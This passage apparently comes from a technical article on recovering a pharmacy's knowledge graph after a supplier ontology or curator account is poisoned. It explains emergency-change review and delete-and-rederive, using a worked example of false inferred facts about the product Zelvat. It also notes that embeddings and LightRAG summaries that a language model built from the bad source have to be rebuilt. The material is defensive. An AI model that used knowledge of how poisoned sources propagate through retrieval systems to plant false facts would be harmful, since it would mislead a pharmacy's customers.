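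A delay also holds up true corrections. If a supplier discovers that Zelvat is contaminated, customers need that information immediately. An emergency route could skip the waiting period but still require a second approver. Attackers would have reason to call their own changes urgent, so the pharmacy should review emergency changes again afterwards.

All of this assumes that somebody will notice the false statement during the wait. That is likely if a curator's account has been compromised, because its real owner may see edits they didn't make. But an insider's plausible lie about an obscure product could go unnoticed for longer than any practical delay.

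### Taking a source out again

Suppose the pharmacy learns that an attacker has controlled a supplier's ontology for months. Deleting the supplier's lines is not enough if the system stores inferred facts. With the sources written as S₁, S₂ and so on, and the bad source as Sₖ, the pharmacy wants

Cl(all sources except Sₖ)

but if it deletes only the supplier's own lines, it is left with

Cl(all sources) − Sₖ

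The second graph still contains everything the reasoner derived using the supplier's statements. It may also lack true statements that both the supplier and other sources made, unless the pharmacy stored each source's statements separately.

One remedy is to discard all inferred facts, remove the bad source along with its mappings and identity links, and run the reasoner again. This is simple and hard to get wrong. The web reasoner described by Polleres and colleagues processed a billion triples in a few hours, so rerunning the reasoner would probably be fast enough for most organisations.

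A faster method, usually called "delete and rederive", changes only what depended on the source:

1. Delete the source's statements and the mappings and identity links to it.
2. Delete every inferred fact that the reasoner could have derived using any of them, then everything derived from those facts, and so on.
3. Put back the facts that still follow from what remains.

The supplier's false rule and the two mappings had together made every Supplement a Medicine. The method would treat the facts about Zelvat as follows.

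| Inferred fact about Zelvat | After withdrawal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is an OverTheCounter product | Gone | It followed from a mapping to the supplier |
| It is Licensed | Gone | It followed from the supplier's axiom |
| It is a Medicine | Gone | It followed from Zelvat being Licensed |
| It is a Restricted Product | Gone | It followed from Zelvat being a Medicine |
| It is a Product | Stays | Every Supplement is a Product |

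The last fact shows why the third step is necessary. The reasoner had two ways to derive that Zelvat is a Product, because every Medicine is a Product. The second step deletes the fact because one derivation depended on the supplier, and the third step restores it from the pharmacy's own axiom.

The pharmacy could use the same calculation before a release. For each supplier, it could list the important facts that the graph would no longer infer without that supplier. If 40,000 products would no longer be classified as medicines without one supplier's ontology, somebody should look at that supplier's axioms. A fact that rests on one source isn't necessarily false, so this check works better for deciding what to review first than for rejecting updates.

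Some effects of a bad source remain after the graph is clean. The pharmacy has to retrain any embeddings that used the source and rebuild any summaries that a language model wrote from it. LightRAG's merged descriptions can't be traced to single documents, so the safest course is to rebuild them from the remaining documents. Other organisations may have copied the graph. The pharmacy can tell them about the false facts, but it can't make them withdraw anything.

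Withdrawing a person's edits is harder than withdrawing a supplier's. If an attacker takes over a curator's account and the pharmacy knows when it happened, it can remove everything the account has entered since. An insider, however, may have entered thousands of true facts over ten years, and removing them all would damage the catalogue. Because the pharmacy could no longer trust that person's entries, it would have to recheck them one by one, starting with the axioms and identity links, since each of those can affect the most products.
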